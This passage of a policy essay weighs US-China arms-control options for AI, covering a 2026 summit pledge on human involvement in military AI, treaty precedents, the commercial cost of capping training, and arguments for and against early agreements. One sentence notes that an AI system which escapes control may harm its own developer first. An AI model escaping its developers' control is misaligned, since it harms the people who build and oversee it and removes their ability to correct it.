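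At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could restrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Armies that do not yet trust AI to decide alone give up little by promising this. Each side would also find it hard to check the other's compliance, because it cannot see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved the AI's.

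Small agreements may still lead to larger ones. Scharre and Lamberth note that the leading powers met to discuss arms control in 17 different years between 1874 and 1938, often without result, and that successful treaties have tended to build on earlier ones.

### Whether weapons are the right comparison

AI has many uses besides war. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and say that a "no AI" rule would be like a promise in the 1890s not to industrialise. They conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that states may be able to limit particular uses. Governments have agreed to ban some products of industrial chemistry without banning chemistry itself. A cap on training fits this approach less easily, because it restricts the general technology to prevent a few dangerous uses.

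AI's commercial value also changes the condition for accepting a ban. Giving up a weapon usually saves a state money, so c is positive, but a state that limits AI training loses tax revenue and investment, so c is probably negative and the other gains have to be larger to compensate. Governments also owned the weapons in the five historical cases, whereas private companies build the leading AI models, so the US government would have to pass a law or reach a deal with its own industry before it could keep a promise to China.

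Restraint is easier with AI than with weapons in one respect. A stored mine or missile seldom harms its owner, but an AI system that escapes control may harm its developer first, as OpenAI's pauses showed. A government that feared such an accident would have some reason to slow down on its own, because the fear would lower v, the value of its next model, as well as changing how much harm it expected from other countries' models.

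### Three views of early agreement

One argument for limiting AI early, while governments have little to give up, is that a treaty can be useful long after they join it. The landmine treaty has slowed Finland's return to mines, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave other governments a standard by which to condemn the Soviet programme. Under an early AI treaty, governments could train inspectors, get companies used to inspections and agree on how to measure a training run before anyone had much reason to cheat. If governments wait until the danger is plain, the companies may be richer and the armed forces may already depend on the technology.

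Sceptics answer that parties drop agreements that required them to give up little once those agreements start to constrain them, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty and Anthropic with its promise to pause. A weak treaty can even do harm if it leads governments to think they have dealt with the problem, as the Biological Weapons Convention led some to think while the Soviet Union built its secret laboratories. On this view, governments should save their effort for a time of real fear, such as after the Cuban missile crisis, when they might accept strict limits and the inspections to enforce them. But that fear may come only after the disaster that the limits were needed to prevent.

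Others argue that weapons treaties are the wrong comparison. They think most of the danger comes from accidents and careless companies, which governments already know how to regulate in other industries. Aviation authorities ground unsafe aircraft, and bank supervisors work inside the banks they watch. People who hold this view consider the ozone treaty a better precedent, because it limited a profitable civilian product and governments tightened it as chemical companies developed substitutes. Domestic regulation could make American companies safer even if China agreed to nothing. It would work less well if a government came to think that safer models took longer to build and that its rival would not wait.
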